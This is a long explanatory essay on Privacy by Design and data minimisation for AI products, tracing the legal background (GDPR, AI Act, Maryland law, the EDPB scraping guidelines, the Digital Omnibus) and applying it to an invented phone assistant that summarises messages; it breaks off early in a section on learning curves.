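# Privacy by Design for AI systems: data minimisation and the limits of protecting data after collection

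## What Privacy by Design and data minimisation require of an AI product

Privacy by Design is an approach to building information systems in which designers decide how to protect people's privacy at the start, alongside the system's other requirements, instead of adding protection to a finished product. Its central requirement is data minimisation, the rule that an organisation should handle no more personal data than a stated purpose needs. Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable living person, including a text message, the number it came from and the time it arrived.

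Privacy by Design dates from the 1990s, when regulators worried about telephone exchanges, toll roads and customer databases. It is harder to apply to AI products because a model that has read more of someone's correspondence can often write a better reply, and many of the strongest models run only on their makers' servers, so the correspondence has to be sent there. Post-collection safeguards, such as encryption, secure hardware, anonymisation and scheduled deletion, protect personal data after the data have left the user's device. Advocates of minimisation often object that these safeguards cost too much or require users to trust too many people. The strength of that objection depends on the safeguard, and the assumption that people are safer whenever a company collects less also needs testing.

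### From a 1995 report to European law

In August 1995 the privacy regulators of the Netherlands and of Ontario, Canada, published a joint report in two volumes. The Dutch volume, the Registratiekamer's *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (1995), divided a generic information system into five processes and examined whether each one required the user's identity. It found that a pseudonym works just as well for logging in, controlling access and keeping an audit trail. Granting privileges and charging for use required a real identity only in some cases, such as when a user had to be held accountable for abusing the service. The Registratiekamer therefore proposed an "identity protector", a component that confines the user's identity to one part of the system and passes only pseudonyms to the rest. It also told designers to start by determining which personal data the system needed to work, and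 how much. The best options were to record nothing, or nothing that pointed to an individual.

Ann Cavoukian, who worked on the Ontario side and later became the province's privacy commissioner, turned this line of thought into seven principles. By her own account on the website of Standards University, she formally launched them in 2009. As set out by Cavoukian, in *Privacy by Design*, they are, in brief:

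1. Prevent privacy problems before they happen.
2. Make privacy the default setting, so that a user who does nothing still has protection.
3. Embed privacy in the architecture of the system.
4. Keep full functionality, and reject needless trade-offs between privacy and other goals.
5. Secure the data over their whole life, from collection to destruction.
6. Keep practices visible and open to independent verification.
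7. Put the interests of the individual user first.

Cavoukian includes data minimisation in the second principle, privacy as the default, rather than making it a separate principle. It sits beside limits on collection, use, retention and disclosure, and it asks designers to start with interactions that do not identify anyone. This placement makes sense because a privacy setting protects only the people who find it, while not collecting the data protects people whether or not they change any settings.

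Cavoukian's fifth principle calls for encryption, access control, logging and secure destruction, all of which apply to data already collected. Encrypting a stored message is consistent with her statement that Privacy by Design offers no remedies for privacy infractions once they have occurred, because encryption protects the message before anyone misuses it. Privacy by Design is therefore compatible with safeguards applied after collection, but it gives grounds to object when a company uses them as an excuse to collect data it does not need.

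In October 2010, the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners officially recognised Privacy by Design. Its *Resolution on Privacy by Design* (2010), passed in Jerusalem, called the approach "an essential component of fundamental privacy protection" and invited the commissioners to work the principles into their countries' legislation.

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing (Article 5(1)(c)). "Adequate" means that a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must also use enough data to do the job properly. Because necessity is relative to a purpose, the rule depends on the principle of purpose limitation in Article 5(1)(b), which requires controllers to collect data for specified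 and explicit purposes and forbids them from later using the data in ways incompatible with those purposes.

In Article 25, the European Union turns these principles into a design duty. The first paragraph requires controllers to adopt suitable technical and organisational measures, both when choosing the means of processing and during the processing itself. They may take into account the state of the art, the cost, the context and the risks to people. The only measure it names is pseudonymisation, which replaces direct identifiers while the means of linking the data back to a person still exist. A company can apply it long after collection. The second paragraph requires controllers to process, by default, only the data that each specific purpose needs. This limit covers the amount collected, the extent of the processing, the storage period and the number of people who can access the data.

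Cavoukian's fourth principle treats most trade-offs as avoidable, while Article 25(1) of the GDPR lets a controller argue that a safeguard is too expensive for the risk it removes. The article's paragraph on defaults does not mention cost. A company can therefore cite server costs when it chooses between two kinds of encryption, but the same argument is much weaker as a justification for collecting data that the purpose never required.

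*Recital 69* of the EU's AI Act of 2024, one of the explanatory statements that precede the Act's articles, confirms that data minimisation and data protection by design apply throughout the lifecycle of an AI system that processes personal data. It lists measures providers can take, in no order of preference, including anonymisation, encryption, and technology that brings the algorithm to the data so that training doesn't require copying or transmitting the raw data.

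### From principles to engineering

The seven principles won agreement easily, perhaps because they commit engineers to so little. In *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011), Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz objected that the principles were vague and left open how to apply them to a real system. A team deciding whether to store messages for a day or a year can persuade itself that either choice combines privacy with full functionality.

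They proposed starting from minimisation, which at least gives engineers a question they can try to answer: could the system do its job without this piece of data? Their two worked cases show how much data a system can do without. The organiser of an electronic petition needs to know that each signatory is eligible and has signed only once, and cryptographic credentials can prove both without revealing a name. The operator of a road toll that varies with place and time needs the correct fee. A box in the car can calculate the fee and send the total, with cryptographic evidence that it is correct, while the record of journeys stays in the car.

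The toll example also shows a weakness in the word "minimisation". The box still records every journey, so the system as a whole holds about as much data as before, but the operator sees far less of it. *Engineering Privacy by Design Reloaded*, a 2015 follow-up by the same three researchers, accordingly restated the aim as minimising the risk to people's privacy and the trust they must place in others. Designers can do this by collecting less, but also by disclosing less, making fewer copies, avoiding central stores, making records harder to link, or deleting sooner. With this aim, minimisation and post-collection safeguards are less opposed than they first appear. For example, a user may be better off sending a server a whole message it cannot read than half the message in plain text.

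Lawyers found similar faults in the GDPR. In *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, Lee Bygrave argued that Article 25 is unclear about how to reach its goals, is not addressed directly to the engineers who build information systems, and gives them too little incentive to act.

*Operationalizing Privacy by Design* (Cavoukian, 2012) cited the engineers' complaint from the paper by Gürses and her co-authors, and addressed how an organisation should put the principles into practice. The guide assigns tasks to directors, product owners and software engineers, and includes case studies ranging from lotteries to electricity meters. For developers, though, Cavoukian conceded that no single set of requirements would fit every system, and she thought a comprehensive one improbable in the near future. She also described privacy as control over one's personal information, and said this did not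 mean stopping organisations from collecting what they need. This starting point differs from that of the toll box, because someone who controls a large file on a company's server still relies on the company to honour the controls.

Two years later Danezis, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2014), writing for ENISA, the EU's agency for network and information security, reached much the same conclusion. They found the approach promising but said it lacked mechanisms for building privacy into system development, and they observed that developers concentrate on making the functions work. They also argued for settling privacy early, because people have limited control over their data once they have given it away and penalties usually arrive after the breach or misuse.

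Jaap-Henk Hoepman, a Dutch computer scientist and one of the co-authors, responded to the vagueness with eight practical design strategies, each expressed as a verb that a designer can act on. The first four in the table concern the data, and the other four concern the organisation's conduct. The right-hand column applies them to an invented product, a phone assistant that summarises incoming messages and drafts replies.

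| Strategy | Instruction to the designer | In the phone assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | Process as little personal data as possible | Read only the conversation the user has opened |
| Hide | Keep data out of plain view and hard to link | Encrypt messages on the network and on disk |
| Separate | Process data in separate compartments | Hold billing records apart from message text |
| Aggregate | Use the coarsest detail that still serves | Count how many drafts users accept, without the wording |
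| Inform | Tell people what happens to their data | Show when a message leaves the phone |
| Control | Give people a say in the processing | Let the user exclude a conversation |
| Enforce | Back the privacy policy with real controls | Deny staff access to messages unless someone approves it |
| Demonstrate | Be able to prove compliance | Keep access logs for an auditor |

A team can work through the strategies in a design meeting, which is hardly true of the seven principles. But the strategies do not specify quantities, so the assistant's maker cannot learn from "minimise" whether five earlier messages are enough or fifty are needed. The strategies can also conflict. For example, the access logs that help a company demonstrate compliance also record whose messages somebody looked at.

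### Training, inference and the path of one message

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. Training is the process that sets them. The training software feeds example texts to the model, measures how badly it predicts each next word or word fragment, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. In its simplest form one step looks like this:

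new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error on the example

The gradient measures how the error would change if each weight changed a little. Developers repeat the step over huge amounts of text. Inference means using the finished model, with its weights fixed, to compute an output, such as a summary, from a new input.

An AI product can use a message as an input at inference or as a training example, and the consequences for privacy differ. Processing a message as an input does not change the model, though the provider may keep a copy. Training on it changes the model's weights, and deleting the original text afterwards does not reverse that change, a problem that research on machine unlearning tries to solve. The law also treats summarising a message for its recipient and training a later model on it as separate purposes.

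European governments are trying to make it easier to justify using personal data to train AI. In October 2026, member states agreed a position on changes to the data rules, including the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German trade press article, their text would let controllers develop and operate AI systems on the ground of "legitimate interest", without consent. Controllers would still have to weigh that interest against those of the people concerned, who would keep a right to object. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that member states also want to preserve the existing definition of personal data. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its own position until February 2027. A legal ground for training does not settle how much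 data the training needs, so a company with a legitimate interest would still have to explain why it needs these messages in this quantity.

To see what each design gives away, it helps to ask who can read a message at every point on its way. Antignac and Le Métayer (2014), in *Privacy Architectures*, made this question precise. They express minimisation as a statement of what each party may and may not know, and then check it against a description of the system: which component starts out with a value, which one receives it, what each computes, and whom each trusts. One of their examples is an electricity meter. It holds the household's consumption x for each period, applies the tariff F, and sends the supplier only the total:

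Fee = F(x₁) + F(x₂) + … + F(xₙ)

The supplier learns how much to bill without learning when the family cooks or sleeps, but it must either trust the meter's arithmetic or require a proof or a spot check. This replaces some of the household's trust in the supplier with the supplier's trust in a device.

Antignac and Le Métayer also assume that a curious party may compute anything it can from the values it holds, whether or not the designers planned the computation. This assumption is severe for AI products, because a provider that holds the text of a message can, in their sense, know whatever anyone could work out from it, even if the provider promises to produce only summaries.

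Suppose a friend writes to a user of the assistant: "The biopsy is on Thursday, please don't tell Mum." The table shows what happens to this message in the simplest cloud design, where the provider runs the model on its own servers, keeps the requests and later trains on some of them.

| Stage | What exists there | Who can read the message |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Plain text in the messaging app and, with permission, in the assistant | The user, anyone who can unlock the phone, and software with access |
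| Network | An encrypted copy | Nobody on the way, though network operators can see its size, timing and destination |
| Server during inference | Plain text in memory, with the summary and the draft | The provider's software, and administrators with deep enough access |
| Storage | Copies in logs, caches and backups | Staff who hold the keys, intruders who obtain them, and authorities with a valid order |
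| Training set | A selected copy, perhaps without names | Engineers, and contractors who check or label examples |
| Model | Weights that the message has slightly altered | Nobody directly, but someone who queries the model may draw out a memorised passage |

The number of parties who can read a message grows most between the network and the server. Many messaging apps use end-to-end encryption so that only the sender and recipient can read a message, not the app's operator. That protection ends at the recipient's phone. When the assistant forwards the text to a server, the assistant's provider can read it too. Ordinary encryption does not prevent this, because the server has to decrypt the message before it can run the model. Two attempts to close this gap are homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting them, and secure hardware, which is meant to keep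 administrators out of the server's memory.

Removing names from messages before training gives limited protection, because the content can also identify people. The Registratiekamer's pseudonyms suited services that can work without knowing who the user is. Staff at a hotel pool, for example, only need to know that a swimmer is a guest, which a room key proves. But if a message mentions a biopsy on Thursday and a mother who must not know, a relative could recognise the person involved without seeing a name.

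At the last stage, the provider can no longer find the message by searching for it. The member states' draft rules on sensitive data, such as health data, reflect this difficulty. According to KIberblick, a company could have such data in its training material only as an incidental remnant, and would have to delete any it found. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

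### The phone assistant and the decisions ahead

The assistant condenses unread messages into a few lines and drafts replies that the user can edit, send or discard. Its maker decides why and how to process the messages, so it is the controller, even if it rents the model from another company.

A summary requires the unread messages and probably the senders' names. Earlier messages help when the latest one reads "yes, same place as before". Drafting a reply can use more data. The calendar shows whether the user is free on Thursday, the contact list helps distinguish an employer from a brother, and a sample of the user's own messages supplies the tone. Location is also useful if somebody asks how far away the user is. The same conversations also contain photographs and voice notes. Other data are not typed by anyone, such as account and device identifiers, times of use, crash reports, and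 a record of which drafts the user sent, rewrote or discarded. This record is the most tempting material for training because it shows which replies users consider good.

Much of this concerns people who never installed the assistant. The friend with the biopsy has seen no privacy notice and has no settings page, so two of Hoepman's eight strategies, "inform" and "control", will usually help the user but not the friend. The friend's protection depends on what the maker chose not to collect and how well it protects the data it does collect.

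The maker first has to establish which of these items the two functions need, and how much of each, since the hundredth earlier message may add nothing to a summary. If a model small enough for the phone can do the work, the message can stay there, as in the first row of the table. If a request needs a larger remote model, the phone may be able to withhold or disguise part of the text before sending it. To protect whatever is still sent in full, the maker can accept the overhead of computing on encrypted data, rely on secure hardware, or ask users to trust its promises. Then it must decide what to store, in what form and for how long, whether to train on any of it, and how an outsider could check that the running service matches the design. It also has to choose the default settings, which under Article 25(2) must process only the data each function needs.

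## Deciding which personal data the product needs

Under the GDPR, the assistant's maker may process only the personal data necessary for its purposes, so it has to work out what data a summary or a draft reply needs. *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (2025), by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, offers a five-step test: define the purpose and how to measure success, consider less intrusive means, justify the kinds and amount of data, limit retention, and make someone accountable for the decision. The Centre is a think tank within the law firm Hunton, and its funders include the firm and more than 85 member companies. It wants regulators to apply the test flexibly, but a strict regulator could use the same five steps.

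### The five steps applied to the assistant

The team starts by writing down a specific purpose and asking whether it needs personal data at all. "Help people with their messages" is too loose, because almost any data would help. "Tell the user about requests, announcements and proposals in unread messages" is specific enough to test. The team could then measure success by the share of summaries that omit no request, date or change of plan, with human reviewers checking each summary against the original messages. For drafts, the measure could be the share that users send unchanged. The team should also decide in advance what score is good enough, a step the Centre's questions don't cover. Without a target, the team could call any data necessary if it raises the score by a tenth of a percentage point.

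The team then looks for less intrusive means. In European law, an alternative rules out the original plan only if it works equally well. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, repeats this condition in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). When a friend proposes lunch on Thursday, the phone can pass on "free" or "busy" without revealing what is in the calendar, and the drafted reply will be just as good. It is harder to find an equally good alternative for tone. Suppose users send 60% of drafted replies unchanged when the assistant has read a sample of their old messages, and 55% when they choose "formal" or "friendly" in the settings. The setting is less intrusive but slightly less effective, so the condition does not rule out reading the sample. If the team had set its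 target at 50%, however, the setting would be enough.

The team can justify the amount of data it uses by removing some and checking whether the results get worse. For example, it might compare summaries that draw on five, ten and fifty earlier messages, and stop adding messages once they barely improve the summary. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership cites a French case in which a pharmaceutical company wanted the medical records of every active patient at the centres taking part in a prostate cancer research project. Most of those patients did not have the disease, and CNIL, the French data protection authority, rejected the request as disproportionate. It would be similarly disproportionate for an assistant to read every conversation on a phone to summarise three unread ones.

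A company needs a separate reason to keep personal data after collecting it. A server needs the text of a message only for the few seconds it takes to summarise it. If the company keeps the text longer, it should have a specific purpose, such as investigating a crash, and a date for deletion. The Centre would also accept retraining as a purpose if the company documents why it needs each category of data and for how long.

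Finally, the team records who made the decision, who approved it and when they will review it. A useful entry might read "ten earlier messages; with five, too many summaries missed the point; fifty added nothing; review when the model changes". An outsider can challenge an entry like that, and it makes it harder for an engineer to raise the number from ten to fifty for convenience.

A team that worked through these steps might reach the following results:

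| Data | For summaries | For drafted replies |
|---|---|---|
| Unread messages and senders' names | Needed | Needed for the conversation in question |
| Earlier messages | A few, if the latest one refers back to them | A few |
| Calendar | Not needed | "Free" or "busy", if a message proposes a time |
| Contact list | Not needed beyond the sender's name | A label such as "work" or "family" |
| The user's old messages | Not needed | Not needed if the tone setting meets the target |
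| Location | Not needed | Only if somebody asks and the user agrees |
| Record of drafts sent, rewritten or discarded | Not needed | Not needed to write a reply |

### Why "improve our services" empties the test

The record of discarded drafts doesn't help produce the reply on the screen, so the maker needs another purpose for collecting it. The obvious one is "to improve our services", but with that purpose none of the five steps can exclude anything. Nobody has said which service should get better at what, so there is no measure of success, and nobody can show that a less intrusive method would work equally well. Because a product can always get better, the company never has enough data and never reaches a date when it no longer needs them. Whoever signs off on the five steps could answer every question truthfully and still approve collecting location history and the entire contact list.

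The GDPR should stop this at the first step, since it requires specified and explicit purposes. Most US state privacy laws are more lenient, limiting a business to data reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed, a standard the Centre for Information Policy Leadership finds in sixteen states. JD Supra's *Maryland's New Approach to Data Minimization Creates Unique Compliance Issues* points out that this leaves a business largely free to process the data as long as it discloses its purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Minimization* (2025) calls such rules procedural and contrasts them with substantive rules, which limit a business to the data it needs to provide the product or service the customer requested.

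The maker may still have a good reason to study discarded drafts. It could replace the vague purpose with a narrow one, such as finding out why users reject drafts that suggest a meeting time. That purpose would justify collecting only those drafts, for a few weeks, from users who have agreed to take part. The team could then say what result it was looking for and when it would stop collecting.

### The case for a flexible reading

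The Centre for Information Policy Leadership argues that necessity requires data to serve a purpose but doesn't set a limit on volume. A single item can be excessive if the purpose doesn't require it, while a very large dataset can be lawful if each part of it serves a legitimate need. The EDPB agrees that data minimisation does not forbid training on large volumes of data.

The Centre then argues that the answer should vary over the life of an AI system. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from a broad collection of text, often needs large and varied datasets, which the Centre thinks justifies a looser reading of data minimisation if the developer has suitable safeguards. A finished product usually needs less data. Developers may not know which data matter until they have tested the model. The Centre also argues that the law should let developers of general-purpose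 AI reuse data for socially valuable innovation, with safeguards against misuse, because they cannot foresee every beneficial use. It gives the example of old patient records, which may reveal patterns that help doctors detect a disease earlier.

The second part of the argument changes the test much more than the first. If it is enough that data may become relevant later, the team can never show that any data are excessive today. In the Centre's own survey of regulators, the UK Information Commissioner's Office rejects processing more data just because they might be useful later, and the European Data Protection Supervisor warns that more data do not automatically improve performance. The paper is also inconsistent about the standard. One of its diagrams limits processing to data that are "essential, not merely useful", but also permits additional data when the benefit outweighs the risk.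 Giving the assistant constant access to location would improve a few drafts, so it might pass the second rule, but it would fail the first because it isn't essential to either function.

However, the Centre treats training a foundation model (a general model on which developers build many products) as a separate purpose from building or refining an application on top of it. Even on the Centre's flexible reading, the assistant's maker could not justify training a general model on users' messages on the grounds that it already needs them for summaries.

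### Sensitive data and the search for bias

The most persuasive argument for collecting more data is that it can help detect discrimination. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership gives the example of hiring software, whose developer may need to know applicants' race or gender to check that it treats them fairly. Suppose the software shortlists 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women with similar qualifications. Not collecting gender would keep that fact about each applicant private, but an auditor would then see only that the software shortlisted 48 of 200 people and could not detect the discrimination.

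According to the Centre, the German data protection authorities of Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein take a similar view. They argue in their paper that data minimisation does not simply mean using less data. In their view, the GDPR's accuracy principle creates a duty to protect people from flawed systems, and fulfilling that duty can require processing large datasets to reduce harmful bias. The Centre adds that Article 10(3) of the AI Act requires training, validation and testing data to be sufficiently representative, which may also mean using large and detailed datasets.

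The argument is strong as a reason to hold some sensitive data, but it says less about how much. An auditor can estimate the amount from the standard error, which measures how far the gap between two groups would typically vary by chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shortlisting rates and each group has n people:

standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With 100 men and 100 women, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the 12-point gap is suggestive but borderline. With 400 in each group, the standard error falls to 3 points, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many people, and an auditor who compares many groups needs enough people in each. Even so, a test like this needs hundreds or thousands of labelled cases, and a company can often recruit volunteers to supply them.

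The assistant might misread messages in a regional dialect or from people writing in a second language. To check, the maker could pay speakers to contribute conversations and compare the error rates. It would not need to record every user's ethnicity, let alone guess it from their messages. Fixing the problem may take more data than finding it, since the model may need many more examples of the dialect. In the Centre's hiring example, the developer uses the sensitive data both to test the tool and to fine-tune it, which means training an existing model further for a particular task. The assistant's maker should separately justify collecting the extra examples, with evidence that they reduce the errors.

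### The case for a strict reading

The flexible reading relies heavily on companies to document and review their own decisions. In September 2026 the campaign group Privacy International raised a problem for this approach in *PI's response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, which answered the government's call for evidence, *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies*. It describes how people lose their rights to see, correct and erase their data, or to object to their use, when controllers can no longer identify what personal data they hold, how they process them or what the processing produces. A company in that position can't reliably document a necessity test, even if it acts in good faith.

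Privacy International also warns of the "mosaic effect", in which pieces of information together reveal something that none of them reveals alone. One message sent to the assistant's server about an appointment on Thursday reveals very little, but a year of messages, locations and calendar entries could reveal an illness that nobody mentioned. This is a reason to care about volume even when each item has a plausible use, and it weakens the Centre's claim that necessity has little to do with quantity.

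Some controllers have a better excuse than others for losing track of their data. A developer that trained a model on billions of web pages may be unable to list the people in its training data. But the maker of the assistant could keep an inventory of every field the app sends, so if it doesn't know what data it holds, it has designed the product badly.

Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect on 1 October 2025, sets a stricter standard. The Maryland Attorney General's *Data Privacy in Maryland* explains that a business may collect only data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to "provide or maintain" a specific product or service that the person has requested. A business can judge this by what a reasonable consumer would expect. It may collect sensitive data, including precise location and health data, only when "strictly necessary", and may not sell it. Each violation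 can cost up to $10,000, and a repeated one up to $25,000. According to Bloomberg Law's *Maryland Ban on Personal Data Sales Creates Stricter Compliance* (2025), no comprehensive state privacy law had set such stringent limits before. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership notes that, as of December 2025, other states and Congress had considered the stricter standard and rejected it.

Under this law, the maker can't make a collection lawful by adding a purpose to its privacy notice. A user who asks for a summary has requested only that, and most people would probably not expect the company to train its next model on the text. However, "maintain" could cover fixing faults, and Mondaq's *Maryland's New Privacy Regulation Sets a New Standard for Data Minimization* lists exceptions for preventing fraud, responding to security incidents and running internal operations that consumers would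 reasonably anticipate. A company could try to argue that product improvement is one of those internal operations.

Maryland's standard also suits a shop and its customers better than an assistant that handles messages between two people. It refers to a service requested by the consumer "to whom the data pertains", but the friend who wrote about the biopsy requested nothing. If the message counts as the friend's own sensitive data, the standard, read literally, might forbid the assistant to summarise it, even though the user asked for a summary. However, Maryland excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal data, so much of the web text that developers use to train language models falls outside the strict standard.

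### Regulating use instead of collection

Some critics of minimisation think the law should focus less on what data companies collect and more on how they use it. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) proposed this to President Obama in its May 2014 report, *Big Data and Privacy*. The report's working group included Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, and Craig Mundie, then a senior adviser to Microsoft's chief executive, who also argued for the change under his own name that year. Both companies had an interest in lighter limits on collection, but the argument was mainly technical.

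PCAST distinguished data that people or computers create for a computer to process, such as an email, from data that a sensor picks up from the physical world. A camera or microphone almost always records more than its immediate purpose requires. Engineers often have good reasons for this, since extra signal helps software cope with noise and standard parts are cheaper than special ones. PCAST also argued that nobody can know when data is collected what it will later reveal, because companies can combine sources that look harmless separately and the algorithms that extract sensitive information may not exist yet. PCAST concluded that limiting collection would not be "a broadly applicable or scalable strategy" and could hold back economic growth.

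Slides presenting the findings of PCAST's *Report to the President* said that harm arises when a program processes data, since neither the program nor the data causes harm alone. The report considered use the most technically feasible place to regulate. On this view, the law should allow the assistant's maker to hold the message about the biopsy but punish an insurer that uses it to refuse cover.

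The main reply is that misuse is hard to detect once a company holds the data. A researcher with a test phone can often find out what an app sends to its server, but can't see what happens there afterwards. A regulator usually learns of that from an inspection, a leak or a staff complaint. Privacy International's point about controllers adds to the problem, because a company that doesn't know how its systems process personal data can't report its own misuse. Rules about permitted uses also won't restrain a thief who copies the database.

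Some of PCAST's own findings support limits on collection. The advisers judged that anonymisation and deletion were too unreliable to be the basis of privacy protection, and that a company may be unable even to find all the data it has about one person. If data may reveal unforeseen secrets and nobody can be sure of destroying it, the safest time to intervene is before a company has it. PCAST also accepted that people can, in principle, recognise over-collection of data created for computers. Most of what the assistant handles is data of this kind, including messages, contacts and calendar entries. PCAST's objection about sensors applies better to voice notes, which may pick up someone else talking in the background.

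Limits on collection are not sufficient either. The assistant needs the message about the biopsy to summarise it, and no minimisation rule can stop the maker from misusing data it was entitled to receive. The GDPR therefore regulates both the amount of data, through minimisation, and its use, through purpose limitation. Privacy International also supports restrictions on use and wants the UK to ban some uses of AI outright, including live biometric identification and behavioural prediction. The dispute is over whether rules on use can replace limits on collection. A strong reason to keep both is that outsiders cannot easily see what a company does with the data on its servers.

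### General-purpose models and text from the web

It is hardest to judge which personal data is necessary for the general-purpose model that the assistant is built on. Developers train such models partly on text obtained by web scraping, the use of automated tools to copy information from public websites. Much of this text concerns identifiable people who wrote for other reasons and have never heard of the developer.

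The EDPB adopted draft guidelines on scraping data for generative AI on 7 July 2026. It took comments until 30 October, and by mid-November its consultation page showed no final version. The draft covers private organisations that scrape data themselves or reuse a dataset that another organisation has scraped. It does not cover a company's use of its own customers' data, although the GDPR still applies to that. The guidelines are therefore relevant to the model that the assistant's maker builds or rents, but they do not settle whether the maker may train on users' messages.

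The EDPB wants developers to set precise criteria for what they will collect before they start, and to consider using synthetic data (artificial examples) instead of real people's data. They should also map what their sources contain and filter out categories of data they don't need, such as bank transactions or location data. The EDPB also wants them to skip some types of website entirely, such as social networks used mainly by minors, and any site that clearly opposes scraping. A site can show its opposition with a robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors which pages to avoid, or with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to admit only humans.

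The EDPB asks developers to use filters that recognise personal data by their format during and after collection and, where feasible, to replace real data with synthetic data, or to anonymise or pseudonymise them. A format filter can find a telephone number because it is a string of digits of a certain length, but it would miss a forum post that said "The biopsy is on Thursday, please don't tell Mum". Developers therefore have to protect sensitive text mainly through measures taken before collection.

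The EDPB's draft guidelines are weakest on how a developer should define its purpose. A developer often doesn't yet know what people will do with a general-purpose model, so the EDPB recommends describing the objective of the development instead, in particular whether it is commercial, public or for scientific research, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation. "A commercial model for external customers" is a more honest description than "improve our services", but it excludes hardly any more data. Recipes, court reports and a stranger's blog about her divorce could all make a commercial text model better. The EDPB tries to limit collection through its necessity condition, and says that narrowing the criteria, instead of scraping a wide part of the internet, "may be crucial". But a developer could only show that a narrower collection works equally well by training one model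 on each collection and comparing them, which the EDPB does not ask for in the draft.

Necessity is only one condition for relying on a legitimate interest. The developer must also weigh its interest against those of the people affected, and the draft is clearer about this than about necessity. In one example, an organisation that collects numerous voice recordings for a voice generator, without measures to protect the data or prevent malicious reuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. In another, a developer of a text model uses only freely accessible content that people have manifestly made public, leaves out copyright-protected material whose owners have objected, limits memorisation, helps people exercise their rights and publishes its sources. The EDPB considers that the balance may generally favour this developer.

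Processing special categories of data, such as health, ethnic origin and political opinion, requires a further exemption because the GDPR prohibits it in principle. A scraper will collect some of these data even if its operator doesn't intend to. The EDPB draws on the EU Court of Justice's 2019 judgment in *GC and Others*, which held that the prohibition binds a search engine only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. The EDPB thinks similar reasoning could cover a developer that collects sensitive data only incidentally, can't reliably identify them beforehand and takes measures to keep them from spreading. Those measures include filtering before collection, deleting any sensitive data found afterwards, and testing whether anyone can extract sensitive data from the finished model.

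Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), published by lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs, questions this comparison. A search engine can remove a result for the person who complains, but the developer of a trained model has no equally dependable way to remove personal data. Filtering the model's output hides the data but leaves them in the weights. The lawyers also argue that the EDPB concedes that developers may not know what they have collected, yet imposes duties that assume they do. In their view, developers can in practice comply only by documenting their diligence well, which does not necessarily reduce the intrusion on anyone's privacy.

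This criticism is fair for a crawler that follows every link it finds. It is less convincing for the choices a developer makes before the crawl starts, because a developer can exclude a children's social network without listing the people on it. The assistant's maker has even less excuse when it chooses its own training data, because it knows which apps and fields the data come from.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

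The rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws. A new Article 88c would have recognised legitimate interest as a ground for developing and operating AI, and another change would have narrowed the definition of personal data. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the Commission wanted to take pseudonymised data out of the GDPR's scope, which would have removed the necessity test for much training data.

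Governments first resisted both ideas. In April 2026 Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a compromise text rejected Article 88c. By September the provision had been reduced to a recital, which lacks the force of an article. Industry groups objected in their *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that this did not give businesses enough certainty. The negotiating position of 21 October restored the provision as Article 88bis but left the definition of personal data unchanged. As KIberblick points out, providers already often rely on legitimate interest for training, but this legal basis is contested, and the new article would settle the dispute in their favour.

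The privacy group noyb thinks Article 88bis would do far more. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the text would make processing "in the context of AI" lawful almost automatically, even for people who never used an AI company's products and for chats from decades ago. The Council added references to the right to object and to controllers' organisational duties, but noyb replies that these apply to any processing anyway. Its reading is the most pessimistic. The article relies on the GDPR's existing legitimate interest provision, so much depends on how strictly courts apply the necessity and balancing tests. If they treat the article as a presumption that AI companies' interests prevail, noyb will be largely right.

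Sources disagree on how Germany voted. Rudl reports that it opposed the Council's position, along with Austria and Estonia, whereas noyb counts it among the supporters. In early October, Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in the European Parliament as far apart. Until the institutions agree on a text, the assistant's maker has to plan under the current GDPR. If it wants to train on the message about the biopsy, it must explain why an invented message about an appointment would not work just as well.

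## Measuring how much data a model needs

To show that invented messages would not work as well as real ones, the assistant's maker would have to train a model on each and compare the results. Since about 2020, computer scientists have developed several ways to make such comparisons. Most of their experiments used ratings, census records or small images, so the findings apply only partly to private messages.

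A team can make a training set smaller by including fewer people, recording fewer attributes of each person, or storing coarser values, such as an age band instead of a date of birth. All three matter in European law. According to *Configurable Per-Query Data Minimization for Privacy-Compliant Web APIs* (2022), the EDPB considers the amount of data to include its volume, types and categories, and level of detail.

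The choice of what data to leave out affects who is protected. Leaving 90,000 users out of a training set protects them completely but does nothing for the 10,000 who remain. Dropping location, or rounding the time of each message to the nearest hour, protects everyone a little. *From Principle to Practice* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2023) concentrated on attributes and level of detail partly for this reason. The other reason was that a finished model keeps receiving data from new people, and a smaller training set does not protect them.

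### Learning curves and stopping rules

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as the number of training records grows. To draw one, a team sets some data aside for testing, trains the model on larger and larger samples, measures the error each time and fits a curve through the results. Suppose the assistant uses a small model to flag messages that contain a request, and its error follows this curve, where n is the number of labelled messages:

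error(n) = 0.08 + 0.5/√n

The 0.08 stands for mistakes that more data of the same kind would not prevent, such as those caused by ambiguous messages. The other term shrinks as n grows, but halving it takes four times as many messages.

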